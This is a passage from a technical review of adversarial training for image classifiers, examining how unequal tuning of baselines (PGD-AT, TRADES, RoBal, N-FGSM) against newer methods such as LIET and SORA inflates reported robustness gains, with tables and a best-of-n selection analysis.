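1. For every class, compute an FGSM perturbation of a plain grey image with that class as its label. LIET refreshes these perturbations every 10 or 20 batches.
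2. Add the perturbation for the correct class to the training image, or subtract it, with equal probability. Random noise replaces part of it.
3. Take one gradient step from this starting point to obtain the adversarial example.
4. Update the weights on the cross-entropy loss of the adversarial example plus $\lambda$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the predictions for the clean and the adversarial image.

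The last term closely resembles the penalty in TRADES, so LIET differs from PGD-AT in its loss as well as its attack. Gowal and colleagues had found that the TRADES loss improves robustness with several training attacks, so the penalty may make up for some of the robustness that LIET loses through its weaker attack. A comparison with TRADES could test this, but the benchmark does not include one.

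LIET also had more tuning than PGD-AT. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* sets $\lambda$ to 100 for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 200 for CIFAR-100, and sets label smoothing to 0.6 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.8 for Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so they probably knew more about setting it up than about setting up most of the methods they reimplemented.

In that paper, LIET was 0.25 points less robust than PGD-AT with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, and 0.21 and 0.17 points more robust on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the benchmark, LIET was 0.50 and 0.26 points less robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.11 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. The two methods are about equally robust on these small networks. This is a good result for a method that uses less than a fifth of PGD-AT's computation, but it is not evidence that LIET surpasses PGD-AT.

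LIET reduces training time by less than it reduces computation. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT needed 5.5 times as much arithmetic as LIET but took only 3.5 times as long, because updating the weights and storing intermediate results also take time.

### What shared settings can hide

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method uses them. But a technique that every method uses can still help some methods more than others. The same change in weight decay helped PGD-AT about three times as much as it helped FGSM with a random start.

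A method's rank can depend heavily on the setup. NuAT, which penalises predictions that change too much near each image, is the most robust fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, its AutoAttack accuracy drops to 14.41%, below that of plain FGSM training, and its clean accuracy varies by 14 points between seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet it scores 10.20%, the lowest of all the methods.

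NuAT's low score on Tiny-ImageNet must come from some difference in settings or code rather than from the number of classes, because in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* it scored 19.55% on that dataset, almost twice as much and close to PGD-AT with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, NuAT collapsed in both papers, scoring 13.77% in the earlier one. The method may have a real weakness, or the penalty may be too strong or too weak for this dataset. A search over penalty strengths on CIFAR-100 would help to tell which, but neither paper reports one.

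Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy may also disadvantage methods prone to catastrophic overfitting. In the earlier paper, the checkpoint chosen for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 had 38.66% accuracy under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. An earlier checkpoint might have been more robust under AutoAttack, but choosing by PGD-10 accuracy would not have found it.

The benchmark also uses only small networks and, judging by its scores, a budget of 8/255. Fast methods can fail abruptly outside those conditions, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to a larger network or budget. In the earlier paper, doubling the budget to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 reduced FGSM-PGI from 49.73% to 0.11% under AutoAttack and NuAT from 50.04% to 0.13%. PGD-AT with weight averaging still scored 25.09% and LIET 25.22%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, changing the network from ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 reduced FGSM-PGI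 from 26.76% to 1.54%, although this was a single run. LIET scored 27.33% on the larger network.

The benchmark's shared schedule of 100 epochs may put FGSM with a random start at a disadvantage. Wong and colleagues trained it for 30 epochs and noted that the number of epochs can cause catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark, its CIFAR-10 score varies by 5.3 points between seeds, and a shorter schedule might make it more stable.

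PGD-AT could also train for fewer epochs. At its measured speed on CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with weight averaging could complete about 37 epochs in the time LIET takes for 100. Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% accuracy under their PGD attack after 40 epochs of PGD-AT without weight averaging. Pan and Yao report only 100-epoch runs, so the benchmark measures how much time fast methods save over the same number of epochs, but not how much more robust they are than PGD-AT given the same training time.

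## Plain adversarial training on ImageNet, transformers and unbalanced data

Pang and colleagues warned that their CIFAR-10 settings might not suit other datasets, and later studies on ImageNet, transformers and unbalanced data confirmed this. These studies also found large gaps between well-tuned and poorly tuned baselines. They support the claim that researchers often undertuned the baseline, but contradict the stronger claim that one recipe is best everywhere.

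### A lighter recipe for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes the lists with attention layers, which combine information from all the patches. In ordinary training, transformers benefit from heavy data augmentation, meaning large random changes to the training images. The usual recipe combines mixup, CutMix (pasting part of one image into another), RandAugment (random changes such as rotations and colour shifts) and random erasing of rectangles, with weight decay set to 0.05.

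Transformers did poorly when researchers adversarially trained them with this recipe. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tested whether the recipe, rather than the architecture, was the cause. They trained 32 networks on 100 ImageNet classes to choose settings, then applied the best settings to all 1,000 classes. The perturbation budget was 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet. The training attack took one step to save compute, but the loss was the same as in PGD-AT. The table shows how each change affected XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters.

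| Training recipe | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| + warm-up of the budget over 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| + light augmentation only | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| + weight decay 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

The tuning gap is 13.1 points, larger than any that Pang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Most of it comes from the heavy augmentation. In ordinary training, however, the usual recipe reaches 80.5% clean accuracy, against 79.0% for the light recipe. Choosing the settings by clean accuracy in ordinary training would therefore have given the wrong ones for adversarial training, as with weight decay on CIFAR-10.

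The weight decay of 0.5 is not comparable with the 5e-4 used on CIFAR-10, because the optimiser here is AdamW. It applies weight decay separately from its adaptive steps and typically uses much lower learning rates. AdamW did badly on CIFAR-10, but it is a standard choice for transformers.

Warm-up made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but on the 100 ImageNet classes, warming up the perturbation budget over 20 epochs raised a small transformer's accuracy under the first attack in AutoAttack from 30.5% to 34.9%. On the full dataset, a ten-epoch warm-up raised the accuracy of the larger XCiT-S12 by only 0.7 points, about one standard error for a test on 5,000 images. So the size of an effect can change even between a subset of ImageNet and the full dataset.

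Debenedetti and colleagues also trained three other networks with both recipes.

| Network | AutoAttack, usual recipe (%) | AutoAttack, light recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08 | 44.44 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08 | 34.72 |

DeiT-S is a more conventional transformer, PoolFormer replaces attention with simple averaging, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with some design features from transformers. ConvNeXt-T's training collapsed under the usual recipe. PoolFormer's training collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5, one of the light recipe's three settings, so its version of the recipe kept 0.05. The light recipe helps all four networks, but the gain ranges from less than 1 point to more than 40.

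The comparison with older convolutional networks was less even, because Debenedetti and colleagues took the score of their main baseline, a ResNet-50 with 35.5% AutoAttack accuracy, from earlier work and did not re-tune the model. XCiT-S12's 6.3-point lead therefore mixes the effects of architecture and tuning. ConvNeXt-T is a better comparison because it is similar in size and was trained with the same recipe, and it beat XCiT-S12 by 2.7 points. Transformers are clearly suitable for adversarial training, but these results do not show that they are more robust than convolutional networks.

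### Heavy augmentation from a better starting point

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, overturned the advice to avoid heavy augmentation. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, they found that ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed from random weights, but it succeeded when they started from a network already trained to classify clean ImageNet images.

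They added one change at a time and trained against a two-step attack. The table's last column is for a transformer with a ConvStem, a few small convolutional layers that replace the initial step of cutting the image into patches.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ViT-S (%) | ViT-S with ConvStem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| + clean pre-training | 41.6 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
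| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

All figures are AutoAttack accuracies. Clean pre-training helps every network. Heavy augmentation then adds 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T but makes almost no difference to the transformers within 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues conclude that transformers need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. This explanation is plausible, but their main comparison has no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so the gain in the last row may come from longer training alone.

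The total gain for ConvNeXt-T is 11.5 points, but this is measured from the weak baseline in the first row. The same network had already reached 44.4% with the light recipe of 2022, the best earlier recipe, and the training changes improved on that by only 4.2 points. In their introduction, Singh and colleagues report a gain of 5.8 points over the 2022 result for small networks, which also includes 0.9 points from adding a ConvStem and 0.7 from adding a third step to the training attack.

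Singh and colleagues compared their networks with the published scores of rival networks, without retraining those networks. They also tested whether the extra attack step explained their lead. Over 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem scored 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two, so it still beat the 2022 network when both used the same number of steps. They argue that 50 epochs of their training take less compute than the earlier recipes, but they leave out the compute used for clean pre-training.

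Several other settings had different effects than on CIFAR-10. Changing weight decay or label smoothing around the default values did not affect robustness, and weight averaging had little or no effect. Debenedetti and colleagues had suggested that high weight decay helped them because they had removed heavy augmentation, which also limits overfitting. If so, weight decay should matter less with heavy augmentation, as Singh and colleagues found. Longer training also helped, although Rice and colleagues had seen severe robust overfitting on ImageNet. Heavy augmentation probably delays that overfitting, so the best stopping time depends on the augmentation too.

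The best recipe also depends on the attack. Singh and colleagues tested their networks against $\ell_2$ attacks, which limit the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. Heavy augmentation lowered ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under these attacks from 42.4% to 38.1%, but raised it under the usual per-pixel attacks. The 2022 version of the same network scored 45.3% under the $\ell_2$ attacks, 7 points above the final 2023 version, although neither was trained against them.

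### Unbalanced data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many images and most have few. Networks trained on such data tend to favour the common classes. RoBal (Wu et al., 2021) adds four components to PGD-AT to counter this. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested whether RoBal needs all four in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*.

They started from PGD-AT and added the components in turn, keeping RoBal's settings. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the PGD test attack took 20 steps.

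| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 54.91 | 28.05 | 26.75 | 21 |
| + balanced softmax | 70.21 | 31.91 | 29.48 | 21 |
| + cosine classifier | 71.99 | 34.73 | 28.43 | 22 |
| + TRADES penalty | 69.31 | 34.87 | 28.64 | 39 |
| + class-dependent margin (full RoBal) | 70.34 | 35.93 | 29.54 | 39 |

Balanced softmax alone matches full RoBal under AutoAttack in about half the training time. It changes the cross-entropy loss to

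$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of training images in that class. The counts favour common classes during training, so the network must learn a higher score for a rare class to reach the same loss. At test time the counts disappear, which removes much of the bias towards common classes.

RoBal's advantage of 4 points under PGD is misleading. Most of it comes from the cosine classifier, which scores classes by the angle between two vectors. The classifier raises PGD accuracy by 2.8 points but lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1. Yue and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, a form of gradient masking.

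Yue and colleagues also found that RoBal's code did not follow the learning-rate schedule in its paper. The code cut the rate at every epoch after the 60th, until it reached 1e-26 at epoch 80, so the network had effectively stopped learning long before the end. When they used the published schedule, robust accuracy fell steadily after the first learning-rate cut. RoBal had therefore benefited from accidental early stopping, much as TRADES had.

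RoBal was also undertuned. Yue and colleagues raised the number of attack steps in training from 5 to 10, the weight decay from 2e-4 to 5e-4, the batch size from 64 to 128 and the number of epochs from 80 to 100. With these settings, balanced softmax scored 31.78% under AutoAttack and RoBal scored 31.26%. They then tuned RoBal separately, and it reached 31.61%, about 2 points above its original score. REAT, a newer method by Li and colleagues, scored 32.20% in its original form and 31.77% after retraining with the new settings. Five runs of balanced softmax had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the three methods are practically equal.

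This comparison is fairer than those on ImageNet because Yue and colleagues re-tuned a competing method as well as their own. In their search, balanced softmax did best with the weight decay of 5e-4 that Pang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10, while RoBal did best with 2e-4 and a batch size of 64. Plain PGD-AT fell slightly, from 26.75% to 25.76%, when moved to the new settings, but each figure comes from a single run.

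### Augmentation and class imbalance

On balanced CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup did not improve on early stopping. On CIFAR-10-LT, all seven general-purpose augmentations that Yue and colleagues tried raised the AutoAttack accuracy of balanced softmax's best checkpoint. Two specialised augmentations, CUDA for long-tailed data and IDBH for adversarial training, lowered it by 0.3 and 0.5 points. RandAugment helped most, raising the average of balanced softmax over five runs from 31.65% to 34.12%. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the images. RandAugment became more effective as they allowed it more kinds of change, even kinds that reduced robustness when used alone.

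The benefit does not extend to every method. On the same ResNet-18, RandAugment changed TRADES by −0.1 points, MART by −1.0 and REAT by −0.4. It therefore matters which methods receive the augmentation. In their abstract, Yue and colleagues report a gain of 6.66 points over RoBal, using a WRN-34-10 and AutoAugment, a similar technique. But RoBal had no such augmentation in that comparison:

| Method on WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack with AutoAugment (%) |
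|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 32.80 | 37.15 |
| RoBal | 30.49 | 31.87 |
| REAT | 33.20 | 35.74 |

If every method uses AutoAugment, the lead over RoBal shrinks to 5.3 points and the lead over REAT is 1.4 points. The lead over RoBal is probably still overstated, because RoBal's score without augmentation comes from its original settings.

The ranking changes on CIFAR-100-LT. With AutoAugment, balanced softmax reaches a robust accuracy of 18.90% on ResNet-18 and 21.43% on WRN-34-10. AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, reaches 19.37% and 21.60% with the same augmentation, even though it doesn't correct for class imbalance. Balanced softmax is the most robust method only when the others are trained without augmentation. It may still be the better choice, because AWP's clean accuracy is more than 7 points lower on both networks.

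Research on long-tailed data has since turned to the rare classes, because an average over all classes can hide poor results on them. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that combinations of adversarial training with standard remedies for imbalance still perform poorly on rare classes, and proposes a two-step method to improve performance on those classes. *TAET* (2025) proposes another two-stage method and a new metric, balanced robustness, on the grounds that existing metrics are inadequate for such data. A re-tuned balanced softmax with augmentation is now the natural baseline for such methods.

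### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many users have too few images to train a robust network from scratch, so they adapt a pretrained one. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) compared PGD-AT and TRADES for fine-tuning 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs, and each had between about 1,000 and 7,000 training images. Earlier benchmarks had used the same training settings for every network, but Heuillet and colleagues ran a separate 140-minute search for each combination of network, loss, dataset and fine-tuning method. The search covered learning rates, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, with separate values for the pretrained part and the new output layer.

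They trained at a budget of 4/255 with the same ten-step attack for both losses, then tested each network on clean images, on images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise, and under three versions of AutoAttack with different limits on the perturbation. They mostly report these results as rankings or sums. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network, TRADES ranked above PGD-AT for 31 of the 40 pretrained networks.

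Each network's sum covers five tests on each of six datasets, so dividing it by 30 gives the network's mean accuracy. ImageNet-22k in the table is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

| Network and pre-training | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k | 53.3 | 66.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 47.3 | 52.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet-22k | 43.7 | 50.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet | 29.9 | 55.0 |
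| ResNet-50, adversarial training on ImageNet | 39.3 | 32.8 |

TRADES leads by much more here than the 1 to 2 points it gained on CIFAR-10 under matched settings. Part of the difference probably comes from hyperparameter searches that failed to find good settings. The three ConvNeXt-T networks have the same architecture and similar pre-training, but with PGD-AT one scores 13.8 and 17.4 points lower than the other two. Poor settings on some of the datasets are a more likely cause than the order of the pre-training.

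Equal search time does not guarantee that every method is well tuned. Larger networks completed fewer trials in 140 minutes, and the search scored each trial on a quarter of the validation images, which was only 63 images for the satellite photographs. It also minimised each method's training loss instead of maximising robust accuracy. If PGD-AT is more sensitive to its settings than TRADES, a short and noisy search would put it at a disadvantage.

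TRADES may have been undertuned as well. Heuillet and colleagues fixed β at 1, arguing that PGD-AT has no equivalent setting to tune, but a higher β had made TRADES much more robust on CIFAR-10. The study also has no runs with untuned settings, so its results don't show how much the search improved either method.

The best starting network depended on how long fine-tuning lasted. Five of the 40 networks had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet, including four from Singh and colleagues. Such networks took the top places after five epochs and when only the output layer was trainable. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth, behind eight networks pre-trained without attacks.

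## How unequal tuning produces apparent gains

A baseline can be undertuned even when researchers act in good faith. They know their own method best and keep improving it until it performs well, but they only need to get the baseline running. The comparisons so far show several ways a baseline can fall behind.

Another case comes from *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). SORA is a single-step training method that adapts its step size to the curvature of the loss. The paper compares it with N-FGSM, which starts from larger random noise than earlier single-step methods and does not clip the result to the budget. The comparison covers several datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes.

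| How the baseline falls behind | Case | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Its score comes from an older paper | PGD-AT in the comparison by Wong and colleagues: 45.80% as published, 50.69% retrained | 4.89 |
| It keeps an old default | PGD-AT on WRN-34-10 with weight decay 2e-4 instead of 5e-4 | 3.47 |
| Only the new method's settings suit the dataset | N-FGSM on PathMNIST: 18.84% with its CIFAR-10 settings, 37.08% after a small search | 18.24 |
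| Only the new method gets a general technique | RoBal on long-tailed CIFAR-10 without AutoAugment | 1.38 |
| The shared settings come from a search around the new method | RoBal with settings chosen for balanced softmax | 0.35 |

The sizes are not comparable because the attacks and datasets differ, and the last loss is within the noise. The last route is still the hardest to notice, because a table looks fair when every method has the same settings.

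Papers often copy other methods' scores because retraining a dozen methods takes a lot of compute. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) proposed RPAT, a penalty that makes the network's output scores change in proportion to the perturbation, and compared an extended version, RPAT++, with twelve other methods. For each of these methods, they used the best score they found in the original papers, two later papers and some new runs. This favors the other methods more than the usual practice does, but it doesn't ensure that they were all trained with the same recipe.

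RPAT++ builds on ReBAT, which includes weight averaging and a gentler learning-rate schedule. On WRN-34-10, RPAT++ scores 54.97% under AutoAttack. That is 3.37 points higher than EWAT, which reweights the training images, and 2.32 points higher than PGD-AT with weight averaging. It is 0.19 points higher than ReBAT, the method with the most similar training.

Rerunning a competing method can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested curriculum adversarial training, which strengthens the attack as training proceeds, in *Ignition Phase*. In preliminary runs under a standard evaluation, it often had higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT but not consistently higher robust accuracy, despite earlier claims that it performed better.

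A new idea can be hard to separate from a general technique that resembles it. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) blends the weights from before and after each epoch and continues training from the blend, whereas ordinary weight averaging does not affect training. Testing whether feeding the blend back into training helps requires a comparison with PGD-AT that already has weight averaging.

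### The best of many trials

Trying more configurations raises the expected best score even if the new idea does nothing. Suppose that a new method has no effect, so its robust accuracy varies with the training settings exactly as the baseline's does. Let the scores of different configurations be independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the authors try $n$ configurations and keep the best, its expected score lies above the average by $m_n\sigma$, where

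$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. Any of the $n$ draws can be the largest, and the other $n-1$ must then fall below it, which gives the factor $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$.

| Configurations tried | Expected gain if σ is 1 point | Chance of beating one baseline run |
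|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

If researchers compare ten configurations of a method that has no effect with a single baseline run, the best of the ten beats the baseline with probability 10/11. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best, and ten of them belong to the new method. This holds even if the scores are not normally distributed.

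If the baseline gets $k$ trials, the expected apparent gain falls to $(m_n-m_k)\,\sigma$. With 50 trials for the new method and ten for the baseline, the expected gain is 0.71 points instead of 2.25, so even a small baseline search removes about two thirds of it.

A standard deviation of 1 point is a moderate assumption. Gowal and colleagues measured 0.23 points between repeated runs with the same settings. The AutoAttack scores for the three weight decays that Pang and colleagues tried on WRN-34-10 have a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

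The search that Teymourian and colleagues ran for SORA on CIFAR-10 provides a check on the calculation. Two of SORA's three settings hardly matter on this dataset because the method almost always takes its largest allowed step, so nine runs that differ only in those two settings are close to nine repeats of one run. Their PGD-10 accuracies average 48.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. By the formula, the best of nine should be 0.32 points above the average, and the actual best, 48.85%, is 0.37 points above it. Reporting only that run would raise the result by about a third of a point through noise.

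The assumptions of independence and normality both tend to make the calculation overstate the gain. Neighbouring configurations usually perform alike, so the scores of 50 configurations vary less than 50 independent draws would. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten lies 1.09 points above the average instead of 1.54.

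Real scores also tend to have a long tail of failures on the low side and a ceiling on the high side. SORA's search on PathMNIST covered 27 configurations, with PGD-10 accuracies from 19.90% to 46.85% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The best configuration is 7.0 points above the average and only 3.4 above the median, whereas the best of 27 draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would be expected to land about 16 points above the average. Most of the benefit of this search comes from avoiding the failures. A baseline run once, with settings from another dataset, can easily be one of those failures.

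### Selecting and reporting on the same score

So far, the calculation has not distinguished between configurations that are truly better and ones that were lucky. Write each score as a true value plus noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$. If authors choose the best of $n$ by this score and then report the same score, the expected gain is

$$m_n\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2} \;=\; \underbrace{m_n\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}}_{\text{remains on a rerun}} \;+\; \underbrace{m_n\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

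If $\sigma_t=0.8$ and $\sigma_e=0.6$, the total standard deviation is again 1 point. The best of ten then appears to be 1.54 points above the average, of which 0.98 would remain after a rerun and 0.55 would disappear.

Using validation images removes only the luck that comes from the test images. A network trained with a lucky random seed really is more robust than networks trained the same way with other seeds, so it will also do well on new images. To remove the luck of the seed, researchers have to retrain the chosen configuration with new seeds. Neither step makes the comparison fair, because the 0.98 points are a real gain from the search that the baseline could also have had.

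SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST fell when its chosen configuration was rerun. Teymourian and colleagues set the largest step to twice the perturbation budget for theoretical reasons and calibrated the other two settings on PathMNIST. The configuration they adopted had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of the nine with that largest step, at 45.56%. Over three seeds, it averaged 43.56%, with a standard deviation of 1.66 points. The 2-point drop could be chance, but selecting the highest-scoring configuration makes a drop more likely than a rise.

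The main comparison correctly uses the three-seed average, but the study of SORA's components uses the 45.56% from the search. Without its random choice of step sizes, SORA scored 45.35%, which is 0.2 points below the search score but 1.8 points above the average. The random choice may therefore contribute nothing to robustness on PathMNIST. The adaptive step size clearly contributes, since removing it lowered accuracy to 17.23%.

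Selection also happens across papers. Teymourian and colleagues warn that when researchers across a field tune on the same few datasets, they can indirectly overfit the test images even if every paper uses validation data properly. Methods that lose to the baseline are also less likely to be published, so the published methods are a selected sample.

### Equal settings, equal budgets and budget curves

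The easiest remedy is to give every method the same settings, but this tests each method at a single point that may suit some methods and ruin others. Teymourian and colleagues ran TRADES with β = 6, the value recommended for CIFAR-10, on every dataset. On PathMNIST, their ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scored 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, with no variation between seeds, which is the score a network gets by giving every image the most common label. PGD-AT reached 48.41% under AutoAttack on the same network, so the task was learnable. The result shows that TRADES can fail on PathMNIST with β = 6, but it doesn't rule out that TRADES would work there with a different β.

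An equal tuning budget lets each method find settings that suit it. The difficulty is deciding what to equalise:

- With an equal number of trials, a method with three settings gets a much thinner search than a method with one.
- With equal compute, slower methods get fewer trials. PGD-AT with weight averaging took 2.7 times as long as LIET in Pan and Yao's benchmark, so ten trials of PGD-AT cost as much as 27 of LIET. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the extra trials alone are worth almost half a point.
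- Neither rule counts earlier work. The recommended β for TRADES is the product of somebody's search, and so is a sensible range for the weight decay of PGD-AT.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting accuracy as a function of the budget instead of at a single budget. Researchers sample $N$ configurations at random, train each one and sort the validation scores as $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(N)}$. The expected best score after $n$ trials is then approximately

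$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th score is the best of $n$ draws with replacement. Computing the whole curve requires no training beyond the original $N$ runs. In one of their examples, on sentence sentiment classification, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for up to ten trials and a convolutional network did better with more, so a comparison at a single budget would have shown only one of these rankings.

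The searches on PathMNIST allow a similar comparison between SORA and ELLE, a single-step method that penalises curvature in the loss. Teymourian and colleagues tried 27 configurations of SORA and six of ELLE. Putting their PGD-10 scores into the formula gives these expected best scores:

| Trials | SORA (%) | ELLE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| 6 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

ELLE is ahead with one trial, and SORA is ahead with two or more. But ELLE takes about twice as long to train, so one trial of ELLE uses about as much compute as two of SORA. At equal compute, SORA leads by 1.5 points even at the smallest budget. These figures are rough, since each configuration ran only once and the configurations came from grids rather than random samples.

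The curve also depends on the range of settings searched. Several of SORA's failures occurred at the largest of the three values tried for the numerator in its step-size rule. Without the nine runs at that value, SORA's average rises from 39.9% to 42.8%, and SORA beats ELLE at one trial as well. Authors who know which settings make their own method fail can leave them out of the search, but they seldom know this about a rival method. Because search ranges affect how fair a budget curve is, authors should report and justify them for every method.

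### The baselines in recent papers

Pang and colleagues' default ResNet-18 scored 48.51% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. As a simple check on later papers, the table compares this score with the plain PGD-AT baselines in four papers from 2025 and 2026 that use the same kind of network.

| Paper | Settings of PGD-AT | AutoAttack (%) | Difference from 48.51 | Tuning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* | Close to those of Pan and Yao | 48.68 | +0.17 | Penalty and label smoothing of the new method set for each dataset |
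| Wang and Liu | 110 epochs, weight decay 5e-4, rate drops at epochs 100 and 105 | 46.74 | −1.77 | No search budget reported |
| Teymourian and colleagues | Weight decay 5e-4, cyclic rate with a peak of 0.2 | 46.46 | −2.05 | Searches published for the new method and five rivals |
| Pan and Yao | 100 epochs, weight decay 5e-4, cyclic rate | 44.33 | −4.18 | One shared configuration |

At least three of the four papers use a weight decay of 5e-4, so the old value of 2e-4 no longer explains weak baselines. The scores still span more than 4 points, and reporting the usual settings evidently does not guarantee the usual result.

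The low score in Pan and Yao's benchmark probably comes from a late checkpoint. SORA's baseline, by contrast, also has low clean accuracy (79.17%, more than 3 points below that of Pang and colleagues), which suggests too little training rather than robust overfitting. The timing runs in *SORA* lasted 30 epochs. Teymourian and colleagues present PGD-AT as an upper bound, and SORA scores below it at 43.97%, so the weak baseline does not create a false win. But the baseline makes SORA look closer to PGD-AT than it probably is. The gap is 2.5 points against their baseline and 4.5 against the run by Pang and colleagues, although SORA might also improve with a longer schedule.

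Wang and Liu's baseline is more puzzling because they follow Pang and colleagues' schedule. They average three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the 1.77-point gap. The batch-normalisation mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by only a few tenths of a point in earlier tests, so it cannot explain much either. Adding RPAT raised their baseline by 1.26 points, from 46.74% to 48.00%, which is still half a point below plain PGD-AT in the other code.

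RPAT may still be useful. Wang and Liu trained both methods in the same code with the same settings, and RPAT might also improve a stronger baseline. The gain is unlikely to come from picking the best of several variants, because three versions of the penalty, applied at different layers of the network, all scored between 47.89% and 48.02%. It is still unclear whether RPAT improves PGD-AT in general or only fixes whatever made this baseline weak. Rerunning the comparison from a baseline that reaches 48.5% would settle the question.

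*SORA* reports the most about tuning. Teymourian and colleagues state that they spent at least as much search time on many of the baselines as on their own method. The published searches, however, cover 27 configurations of SORA on each of three datasets and only five to ten for each of five rivals on PathMNIST. The ten configurations of one rival, AAER, produced only three distinct results. The statement about search time may still be correct, because some rivals train more slowly and the paper may not list every run.

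The choice of scores for the main comparison matters more. On PathMNIST, SORA leads N-FGSM by 24.7 points under PGD-10 when N-FGSM keeps its CIFAR-10 settings, but by 6.5 points after a search over N-FGSM's settings. ELLE's best configuration reached 44.21%, slightly above SORA's three-seed average of 43.56%, though its clean accuracy was 7 points lower.

Teymourian and colleagues defend the fixed settings by arguing that a fast method loses its purpose if users must train it many times. They also found that the settings that helped N-FGSM on PathMNIST cut its PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. These are reasonable grounds for judging methods by one configuration across all datasets. But PathMNIST is a poor dataset for applying that rule, because SORA's single configuration came from a search on PathMNIST itself.

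TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, allows a better comparison because nobody tuned any method on it. There N-FGSM is more robust than SORA under AutoAttack on all four convolutional networks, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, while SORA has 0.7 to 3.0 points more clean accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which was also not used to tune SORA, SORA leads N-FGSM by 3.0 points in a single run. SORA therefore looks competitive, with a good balance of clean and robust accuracy, but its very large leads on PathMNIST mostly reflect how the other methods were set up.

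### The same problem in other fields

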